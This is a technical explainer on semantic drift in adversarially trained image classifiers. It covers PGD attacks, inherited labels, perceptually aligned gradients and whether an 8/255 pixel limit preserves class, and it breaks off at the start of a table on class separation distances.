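# Semantic drift in adversarial examples and its effect on adversarially trained image classifiers

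## Adversarial training and the assumption that labels survive

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more resistant to small input changes designed to fool them. During training, an algorithm alters each image so that the current classifier tends to misclassify it, and the classifier learns to assign the original label to the altered image. The procedure is sound only if the altered image still belongs to the labeled class. If the alteration makes a picture of a ship look partly like an airplane, the classifier learns from a label that is doubtful or wrong. Semantic drift is this kind of change in an image's class-relevant content, even if people would still name the original class.

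### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image and returns one score for each of a fixed set of classes. Nearly all current ones are neural networks. Much of the research on drift uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs only 32 pixels wide and 32 high, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The softmax function turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and a loss function measures how badly these probabilities fit the label $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss:

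$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on an image is about 0.11 if the classifier gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gives that class a probability of 0.1. Standard training lowers the average loss over unaltered images and produces a standard model.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) made it widely known that a carefully chosen change, too slight for people to notice, could switch a standard network's prediction almost at will. The paper named such inputs adversarial examples, and the term now covers any input deliberately altered to make a classifier answer wrongly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to the combined effect of many small changes. In a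 linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of $m$, shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$, although no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each), so thousands of tiny shifts can add up to a large change in a score.

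### The ball around an image

An attack without limits would be trivial, since anyone can turn a cat into a dog by swapping the photograph. Researchers therefore fix a radius, $\varepsilon$, and a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The most common rule is the ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, which records only the largest change to any single colour value. The set of images within the radius is the ℓ∞ ball:

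$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\}$$

The ball is shaped like a box, because each colour value may move up or down by up to $\varepsilon$ independently of the others. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets the radius $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this radius allows a shift of eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A pixel's red value of 120, for example, may change to any value from 112 to 128.

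That is a small change to one pixel, but the ball around a single photograph contains about $10^{3780}$ different images. This counts only whole-number values, with 17 possible settings for each colour value away from the ends of the scale. Nobody can check what all these images show.

### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work has used:

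$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches the ball for the image on which the current classifier has the highest loss. The outer part is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to lower that worst-case loss, averaged over images and labels from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the attack runs against the current parameters, and the training step uses the altered images in place of the originals. This step changes the classifier slightly, so the next batch needs a new attack.

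Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Since the attack raises the loss, "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) From a random starting point inside the ball, PGD repeats this update:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(x)}\!\left( x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\!\left( \nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{(t)}, y) \right) \right)$$

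The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which direction to change each colour value to increase the loss. The attack uses only the sign, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full step size $\alpha$, however weak its influence on the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the ball to the nearest permitted value. In practice, the attack also clips values to the valid pixel range of 0 to 255.

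For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a radius of 8, on the 0–255 scale. With those settings, one update of an invented pixel could go like this:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 250 |
| Permitted range | 112 to 128 | 56 to 72 | 242 to 255 |
| Value before the update | 127 | 60 | 254 |
| Sign of the gradient | + | − | + |
| Value after a step of 2 | 129 | 58 | 256 |
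| Value after projection | 128 | 58 | 255 |

The red value overshoots the ball by one level, so the projection returns it to 128. The green value is within its range, so the projection doesn't change it. The blue value is within eight levels of its original but above the scale's maximum, so it drops to 255. The attack updates all the other pixels in the same way at the same time, then computes a new gradient at the altered image.

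PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image in the ball, but there is experimental evidence that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from each of two datasets, and the final losses for any one image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. At larger radii, a network trained against a weaker attack that takes only one large step learned to handle that attack's narrow range of images but showed no robustness to PGD. Many recent training runs use ten PGD steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for such a training iteration at nine times that of an ordinary one.

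PGD can also produce an image that does not fool the classifier. Such an image is not strictly an adversarial example, but training still uses it.

### The inherited label

The label $y$ in the objective belongs to the original image $x$, but the loss applies it to the altered image $x'$. The inner problem uses $y$ to direct the attack, which changes the image to make the classifier less likely to predict $y$. The outer problem then trains the classifier to predict $y$ for $x'$, without anyone relabelling $x'$.

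Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this assumption when they compared adversarial training to a scheme in which a model requests labels for new images, except that "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, described the copied label as inherited and observed that researchers had worked hard on better attacks but paid little attention to the labels.

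Copying is correct under one condition. Write $h(x')$ for the human label, the class that people assign to an image as it now looks. The objective then assumes

$$h(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x).$$

Suppose the condition fails, and an altered photograph of a ship now looks like an airplane to people. The classifier gives "airplane" a probability of 0.8 and "ship" 0.1. Its loss would be a low 0.22 under the human label, "airplane", but training uses the inherited label, "ship", which gives a loss of 2.30. The training step therefore pushes the classifier away from the answer that people would give.

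*Intriguing properties of neural networks* took it as given that a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Goodfellow and colleagues first argued that, because an 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, a classifier has no good reason to react to changes below that limit. This argument is hard to fault, but it covers only changes that the sensor or file format would discard, and a radius of 8/255 is eight times that limit. For their own experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a radius of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, reasoning that each pixel records little more than ink or no ink and that people could still read the altered digits easily. That may well be right for digits, but it does not carry over to photographs, where shading and texture help to show what an object is.

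Later authors tried to meet this condition through their choice of radius. Mądry and colleagues chose the set of permitted changes so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images", and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Croce and colleagues used radii from earlier literature, chosen so that the true label "should stay the same" for ordinary inputs. Both papers state an aim, but neither reports checking what people see at 8/255. The condition fails at a large enough radius because, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any image uniform grey.

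### Intact, ambiguous or changed

An altered image can keep its class, become ambiguous, or change class. If the class is intact, people still see a horse in an image labelled "horse", and the inherited label is right. If the class is ambiguous, the image shows signs of several classes or no clear sign of any. If the class has changed, people see a dog but the label is still "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues drew much the same distinction, calling images "valid" if they still show the labelled class, "ambiguous" if they show no object clearly, and "deceptive" if they show an object of the wrong class. An image is invalid if its inherited label no longer fits. An intact image can also drift, if it picks up some traces of another class but people would still give it the old label.

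In *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Training*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2020) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier at three radii and showed the results for five images. At 32/255 the classes changed completely; a ship, for example, became an airplane. At 16/255 the same ship was hard to tell from an airplane, and a horse had lost its shape. At 8/255 all five images kept their class, though some had a mixed appearance. Five chosen images cannot show how often classes change, and Lee, Lee and Lee acknowledged that they could not rule out ambiguous or changed images at the usual radius.

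Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step PGD attack used in training to a test photograph of a horse, keeping the perturbation within the standard radius of 8/255. The result looked like either a horse or a dog. The standard training attack can therefore make an image's label ambiguous even at the standard radius. Measuring how often this happens requires tests with human viewers.

### How researchers score a classifier

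Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images to which the model still gives their inherited label under a stated attack and radius. In its ideal form, for a classifier $f$ and $n$ test images, it covers the whole ball:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i) \right]$$

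The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Computing this exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Because an attack may miss some adversarial examples, the measured figure is an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to reduce this error. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss based on differences between scores. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth makes random changes without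 using gradients, which helps against models whose gradients are uninformative. A model fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Of 49 published models without random components, 48 scored lower under AutoAttack than in their own papers, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues did much better, with a robust accuracy of 44.04% and a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

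Scores have risen a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench ranking, which average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255. The most robust of them reached 93.6% and 75.28%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.76% and 74.97% for a different type of network. The best standard model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the most robust models are still several points less accurate on ordinary images. They also still misclassify about a quarter of the test images under attack.

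Robust accuracy is measured against the original image's label, the same label used in adversarial training. If an attack turns a horse into a convincing dog and the classifier answers "dog", the test records an error.

Lee and colleagues proposed that ambiguous training images make a classifier less robust by biasing it towards unintended features. They designed a different training attack to avoid such images. Their hypothesis needs testing, because an image can look ambiguous to people without measurably harming training.

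## How projected gradient descent adds and removes class content

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so this gradient determines which features the attack adds to an image and which it removes. The gradient is the product of two factors. The first depends only on the classifier's current probabilities and has the same simple form for every classifier that uses cross-entropy. The second describes how the class scores change with the pixels, and it differs greatly between standard and adversarially trained models.

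### The push on each class score

The scores that enter the softmax function are also known as logits. Substituting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy loss gives

$$L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Now differentiate with respect to one score, $z_k$. The first term contributes −1 if $k$ is the labelled class and 0 otherwise. The second contributes $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is simply $p_k$. In vector form,

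$$\nabla_z L = \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the probabilities and $\mathbf{y}$ is the label written as a list, with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. The entry for the labelled class is $p_y - 1$, which is negative, and the entry for each rival is its own probability. The entries sum to zero. An attack that raises the loss thus pushes the labelled class down and pushes the rivals up by the same total amount, with the largest share going to the strongest rival.

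Take an invented classifier with three classes and a photograph of a horse. The table shows two steps that change the scores directly, each time by twice the gradient. (A real attack can change only pixels.)

| | | Horse | Dog | Truck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Score | 2.64 | 1.61 | 0.00 | |
| | Probability | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.36 |
| | Gradient | −0.300 | +0.250 | +0.050 | |
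| After one step | Score | 2.04 | 2.11 | 0.10 | |
| | Probability | 0.451 | 0.484 | 0.065 | 0.80 |
| | Gradient | −0.549 | +0.484 | +0.065 | |
| After two steps | Score | 0.94 | 3.08 | 0.23 | |
| | Probability | 0.101 | 0.850 | 0.049 | 2.30 |
| | Gradient | −0.899 | +0.850 | +0.049 | |

The dog class gets five sixths of the upward push at the start and about 95% after two steps, because a class with a higher probability gets a larger share of the next push. The truck class's score also rises a little at each step, but its probability ends up roughly where it began.

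The chain rule carries this push from the scores to the pixels:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_x z_k = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k \left( \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

The second form holds because the probabilities of the other classes add up to $1 - p_y$. Each bracketed term is the direction that most quickly raises the score of class $k$ relative to the score of the labelled class. Lee and colleagues described the two effects as erasing the content of the true class and adding content from other classes.

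PGD then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so pixels with small gradients change by as much as pixels with large ones. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the dog score by 1 and lowers the truck score by 1. At the start of the example, the gradient for that pixel is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, so the attack brightens it in favour of dog. If brightening another pixel raises the truck score by 1 and leaves the dog score unchanged, the gradient is only 0.05, but the attack still brightens that pixel by a full step. The altered image moves mainly towards dog and may pick up traces of truck wherever the two do not conflict.

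Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, compared PGD's perturbations with the best ones they could calculate for small linear networks. Under a limit on ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length), the best perturbation for replacing class $j$ with class $k$ follows the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, as in the brackets above. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this best perturbation (1 means the same direction), compared with 0 for random perturbations.

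Standard and robust classifiers also differ in the size of $\mathbf{p} - \mathbf{y}$. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), robust networks give correctly classified CIFAR-10 images a confidence of 60% to 70%, while standard networks often give 95% or more, so the downward push on the labelled class is 0.3 to 0.4 in a robust network and often 0.05 or less in a standard one. The large visible difference between attacks on the two kinds of model must come from $\nabla_x z_k$, the response of the scores to the pixels, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number leaves all its signs unchanged.

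### Noise on one model, features on another

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) displayed loss gradients as images for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks, after only rescaling and clipping, followed edges and other features that matter to people.

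Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with a radius much larger than the one used in training. Their CIFAR-10 networks had trained at 4/255 under the max norm, and the attack used about 32/255 (0.125 on a 0 to 1 scale). Attacks on the standard network produced noisy versions of the original photograph, while attacks on the robust networks produced images that often looked like another class. Blending such an image with the original gave a smooth transition between the two classes. They chose the large radius to make the changes visible, and they acknowledged that changes of this size can alter an image's true class. The images show the direction in which attacks on a robust network change a photograph, but not how much they change it at 8/255.

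A simple mathematical model in the same paper shows how the contrast can arise. The label and one strong input are each +1 or −1, and they agree, for example, 95% of the time. Many weak inputs each have an average of $\eta$ times the label, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,600 weak inputs and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of any single one matches the label only about 54% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it more than 99.99% of the time. A standard classifier relies on that average. An attacker with a radius of 0.2 can reverse its sign by shifting every weak input by 0.2 against the label, which looks like noise to an observer because the shift is only one fifth of each input's standard deviation.

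Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier with a standard loss, adversarial training at this radius drives the weights of the weak inputs to zero. The gradient then involves only the strong input. An attack can fool this classifier only if its radius is large enough to push that input from +1 past zero, a change that anyone looking at the input would notice. The pattern was similar on real images of the digits 5 and 7. A standard linear classifier put weight even on pixels that were very weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored every pixel whose correlation fell below a threshold set by the radius.

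The model explains the noise better than it explains why a robust gradient should point towards another class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with two Gaussian classes, centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and with the same variances. The best standard classifier weights each feature in proportion to its class difference divided by its variance, so a feature that hardly differs between classes can still get a very large weight if it also hardly varies. For example, if $\mu = (1, 0.1)$ and the variances are 1 and 0.01, the classifier's weights, and therefore its gradient, are $(1, 10)$, at an angle of 79° to the line between the two centres. Adversarial training effectively increases the variances. With a moderately strong attacker, the paper's formula gives variances of about 2.62 and 1.11, which reduces the angle to 8°.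 An attack on the robust classifier therefore moves an example in almost the same direction as the line from one class centre to the other.

### Gradients that follow the image manifold

Researchers call gradients "perceptually aligned" when they match what people see. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) credits the term to Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, who had found such gradients with randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over random noise. Adversarial training is therefore only one way to produce them.

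Srinivas and colleagues used the geometry of images to explain why the input gradients of robust classifiers align with human perception. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but most points in that space look like television static. They assume that natural images lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the image manifold. A small move along this surface produces another plausible image, while a small move off it adds noise.

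For a small random change $u$ with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a class output $f$ changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and the average square of this change is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla f\|^2$. If the noise contains only off-manifold directions, the average is $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$, where $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. Dividing one by the other gives

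$$\frac{\text{mean squared change from off-manifold noise}}{\text{mean squared change from all noise}} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2}$$

A model's output barely changes under off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies almost entirely along the manifold. PGD on such a model first moves an image toward other plausible images.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues argued that it still produces this property because a classifier must remain sensitive along the manifold to distinguish, for example, a horse from a dog. Sensitivity off the manifold doesn't improve accuracy on real images, so training can remove it without reducing that accuracy. They did not prove this for neural networks, but their experiments support it. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with three kinds of robustness objective at increasing strength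 and estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. At low strength, the networks reacted more to off-manifold noise than to noise along the manifold. Increasing the strength reduced the reaction to off-manifold noise and left the reaction to noise along the manifold roughly constant. Past a certain strength, both reactions fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

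A move along the manifold can also change something irrelevant to the class, such as the background. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the gradient of an ideal classifier would cover only the parts of an image that are relevant to its class. They checked this on images of digits with an uninformative letter "A" added. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much wider in an adversarially trained network.

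Later work uses these gradients. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) adopts the off-manifold account and uses adversarially trained networks to measure visual distance. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses a classifier trained against PGD to guide an image generator towards a chosen class. It also cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy, so a good test score does not imply that the gradients are visually meaningful. Gradients that can help a generator draw a dog can be a problem in adversarial training, because an attack can use them to add dog features to a picture still labelled "horse".

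### How far the change goes at 8, 16 and 32/255

Projected gradient descent can change the class an image appears to show if the perturbation is large enough. Five pictures by Lee and colleagues were intact at 8/255, often ambiguous at 16/255 and changed at 32/255, although Lee and colleagues used one of them, a bird, as an example of mixed content at 8/255. At 32/255, the bird and two horses had become frogs, and an automobile had become a ship.

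Lee and colleagues made these pictures with an attack based on work by Carlini and Wagner. Such attacks increase the margin of the strongest rival's score over the labelled class's score, $\max_{j \ne y} z_j - z_y$, instead of the cross-entropy. The gradient with respect to the scores is −1 for the labelled class, +1 for the strongest rival and 0 for the rest. In the horse example, the push would be (−1, +1, 0) instead of (−0.30, +0.25, +0.05). The two pushes are similar when a single rival dominates. When several rivals have similar probabilities, cross-entropy spreads its push among them, so the usual training attack may produce more mixtures and fewer clean changes of class than these pictures suggest. Lee and colleagues showed results for ordinary cross-entropy PGD only at 32/255, and they judged all the pictures by eye.

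Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared attacks on normally and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and gave a broadly similar description. At 32/255, attacks often changed the class a person would name. At 16/255, only some images looked partly changed. However, they called perturbations at 8/255 imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with the bird, or with the picture by Bartoldson and colleagues that could be a horse or a dog.

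Addepalli and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks on adversarially trained models changed the class the images depicted. The strongest attacks that preserved the class were two search methods that do not use gradients. This supports the view that the gradient itself adds features of the rival class. The search methods need 5,000 to 10,000 queries to the model, far too many for use in training.

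A measurement without human viewers also suggests that wholesale change begins at a radius of about 32/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one network and showed the original and altered images to four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If the four networks' outputs changed about as much as they would between ordinary images of the two classes, the attack had altered features that networks of this type generally use. If their outputs hardly changed, the attack had exploited a quirk of the attacked network. For adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, successful attacks needed a radius of about 32/255 to alter shared features substantially. This is somewhat reassuring about 8/255, but a partial change can make an image ambiguous well before networks treat it as a new class.

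### A feedback loop during training

Adversarial training generates new attacks on the current model for every batch, so the model's gradients affect the training data. Early on, the model is not yet robust, and the attacks should mostly add noise. As the model becomes more robust, its gradients align better with human perception, and more of the perturbation at a given radius goes into recognisable features of another class. Because each image keeps its original label, training becomes more likely to produce images that no longer fit their labels as the model's robustness improves.

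Addepalli and colleagues gave an example at a perturbation radius of 16/255, a frog that looks partly like a deer but that the model must still learn to call a frog. Their training method also depends on attacks adding real class content. To get class-changing images, they ran large-radius attacks on the model during training and used its predictions in place of human labels.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad, whom Srinivas and colleagues cite, found that training a network to have perceptually aligned gradients can make it more robust. This suggests that alignment may be a cause of robustness as well as a consequence, so the loop may strengthen itself.

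The radius limits this loop by capping how much any attack can change an image, whatever the attack's direction. Alignment also has a limit. Srinivas and colleagues measured it by comparing each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that learns in which direction a noisy picture becomes more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level of robustness and then declined. Networks trained with PGD on small ImageNet photographs also lost both alignment and accuracy when the training was too strong. The study's adversarial training used the ℓ2 norm, so it is unclear where a typical CIFAR-10 model trained at 8/255 under the max norm falls on this curve.

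The loop is also inferred from comparisons between finished models. To test it directly, researchers could save the training images at regular intervals and have people label them. If the loop is real, the share of ambiguous and invalid images should rise as the model becomes more robust.

### Class content that people cannot read

So far, a perturbation has counted as class content if people can recognise it. Ilyas and colleagues challenged this view. They defined a feature as any function of the image that returns a number, and called it useful if that number correlates with the label. A useful feature is robust if the correlation holds under the worst permitted perturbation. They claimed that photographs contain many useful features that are not robust, that people cannot see these features, and that standard classifiers depend on them.

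To test this, Ilyas and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 training image a target class. They used PGD to perturb the image within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 so that a standard model would predict the target, then relabelled the image as the target. A frog image perturbed slightly towards "horse" thus became a training example for "horse". People would consider nearly every label in the new dataset wrong. They then trained a new classifier on this dataset by standard methods and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

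| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next one | 43.7% |

With random targets, a perturbation might add a trace of visible target content, and later work by Goh found that this could account for a little of the accuracy. The fixed targets rule out this explanation. Every altered frog is now labeled "horse", so a classifier that learned from the visible content would call real frogs horses and fail the test. The classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, which means that the perturbations themselves contained information about the target class that carried over to ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions of the experiment and also found that the new classifiers worked on unaltered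 images.

Some adversarial examples lack this property. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for training others, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Crawford and colleagues made similar perturbations at a radius of 16/255 and applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 86% of these images reverted to their original class, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD images kept the target class.

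*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a different explanation. A network can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, but the features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap with the dog feature by 0.1, and an attack activates each of them by 0.05. The dog feature receives 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, although each feature contributes only 0.005. The perturbation looks like noise because it consists of many features that are unrelated to dogs but whose directions overlap with the dog feature's.

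On this account, a classifier can learn from relabelled images because the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are themselves useful. Gorton and Lewis proposed this explanation but did not test it on relabelled data. They studied the link between superposition and robustness. In toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a common image classifier, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. The evidence from real networks is indirect, however, because nobody can yet adjust their superposition and observe the effect on robustness.

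The two accounts are compatible. Ilyas and colleagues described patterns in the data, while Gorton and Lewis described how a network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues found that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples but not necessary, and presented it as a complement to explanations based on data. The relabelling result is consistent with both accounts, since a new classifier could learn from patterns that people cannot see or from mixtures of useful features.

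The dispute over what counts as class-relevant content has limited bearing on whether the inherited label is still right. If such content included everything that a classifier can learn from, most successful attacks on standard models would count as semantic drift, even though people would still see a frog in an image correctly labelled "frog". The label becomes doubtful only when people can recognise what the attack added or notice that something is missing. Drift is therefore mainly a problem for adversarially trained models, because attacks on them change features that people also recognise.

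Ilyas and colleagues also repeated the fixed-target experiment with perturbations from an adversarially trained model. The new classifier scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% when the test labels were shifted by one class, as the training labels had been. It had learned to call frogs horses, so the altered frog images it was trained on must still have looked largely like frogs. However, the perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The usual limit of 8/255 per colour value allows a CIFAR-10 perturbation an ℓ2 length of up to about 1.74, roughly three and a half times as large.

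## Whether a pixel limit can guarantee an unchanged class

Adversarial training is sound if no permitted change alters the class that people see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, expressed this condition as one number per image. The smallest class-changing perturbation of an image $x$ with label $y$ has size

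$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\Delta\| : h(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \}$$

where $h$ is the human label and $\bot$ marks images that people cannot assign to any class. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, nothing in the ball around $x$ shows a different class. Some images in the ball may still show no class at all, because the definition skips them, so the inherited label can fail at an even smaller radius.

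A safe radius for a whole dataset must be smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ for every image $x in it. Nobody can compute $\varepsilon^*(x)$, since $h$ stands for human judgement, but an upper bound is easy to get. If people assign an altered image at distance $d$ from $x$ to a new class, then $\varepsilon^*(x) \le d$. For example, the horses that became frogs in the pictures by Lee and colleagues have an $\varepsilon^*$ of at most 32/255, if one accepts a judgement made by eye. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which requires showing that every image in the ball keeps the original class.

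### A distance that always agrees with people

A better measure of distance might avoid the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for every image $x$, all images of the same class lie closer to $x$ than any image of another class:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } h(x_1) = h(x) \text{ and } h(x_2) \ne h(x)$$

A distance is misaligned if even one image of a different class is closer to the original than an image of the same class, and such cases are easy to find under the max norm. Brightening a dim photograph of a horse by 40 levels moves it 40/255 but leaves it a horse. If an attack can turn the same photograph into a frog at 32/255, the frog is closer to the original than the brighter horse. Training with a radius of 32/255 or more would then make the classifier label the frog a horse, while any smaller radius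 would exclude the brighter horse and leave the classifier without protection against a harmless change.

Designing a distance without such violations is as hard as building a perfect classifier, according to Lemma 4 of the same paper. The proof uses an aligned distance and one labelled image from each class, $a_1, \dots, a_K$, to build a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image $x$ the class of the closest $a_k$. If $x$ is a horse, alignment puts the horse example closer to $x$ than the examples of other classes. The rule is therefore always right, and for CIFAR-10 it would need only ten labelled photographs. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, defined as 0 between two images that the classifier puts in the same class and 1 otherwise.

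Lemma 4 is correct, but alignment is a stronger property than adversarial training needs. Alignment requires any two horses to be closer together than a horse and a dog, even if the horses differ in pose, colour and background. Adversarial training requires only that the true class stay the same within a ball around each image, and a small enough ball can meet that condition even under a crude norm. The lemma therefore rules out a simple distance that separates harmless changes from harmful ones, but it does not show that a pixel limit of 8/255 is too large.

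### Small objects and faint ones

Tramèr and colleagues illustrated misalignment with two ImageNet photographs. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple took an ℓ2 perturbation of length 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry took one of length 22. Random noise of these lengths, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible.

The ℓ2 norm adds up squared changes over all pixels, so a perturbation can repaint a small object without having a large norm. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation with norm 19 spread evenly over them changes each by $19/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.049$, or about 12 levels out of 255. If the perturbation is confined to a patch of 50 × 50 pixels, the same norm allows a change of about 56 levels per value. A classifier that is robust at radius 19 has to ignore a small object such as a pineapple, while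 a smaller radius excludes some imperceptible noise.

The max norm limits how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels can change, so an attack can erase even a large object if its contrast with the background is low enough. Suppose a grey bird with colour values of 136 sits in front of a sky with values of 120. At the usual radius of 8/255, an attack can darken the bird to 128 and brighten the sky to 128, which leaves a blank picture. The same radius is large enough to erase any object that differs from a plain background by 16 levels or less, yet too small to include a uniform brightening by 9 levels, which few people would notice. A radius of 8/255 therefore does not guarantee an unchanged class in general. Most objects in photographs have far more contrast than this bird, however, and the example does not show how many real images are at risk.

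The direction of a perturbation matters as much as its size. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of size 16/255, found by Co and others, that made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain (both are ImageNet classes). A random perturbation of the same size has no visible meaning.

### Classes that lie far apart

The best evidence that 8/255 might be safe comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They measured how far each training image lies, under the max norm, from the nearest training image with a different label, then repeated the measurement with randomly assigned labels for comparison. The table gives the smallest distances on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones.

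| Dataset | Usual radius | Smallest distance, real labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
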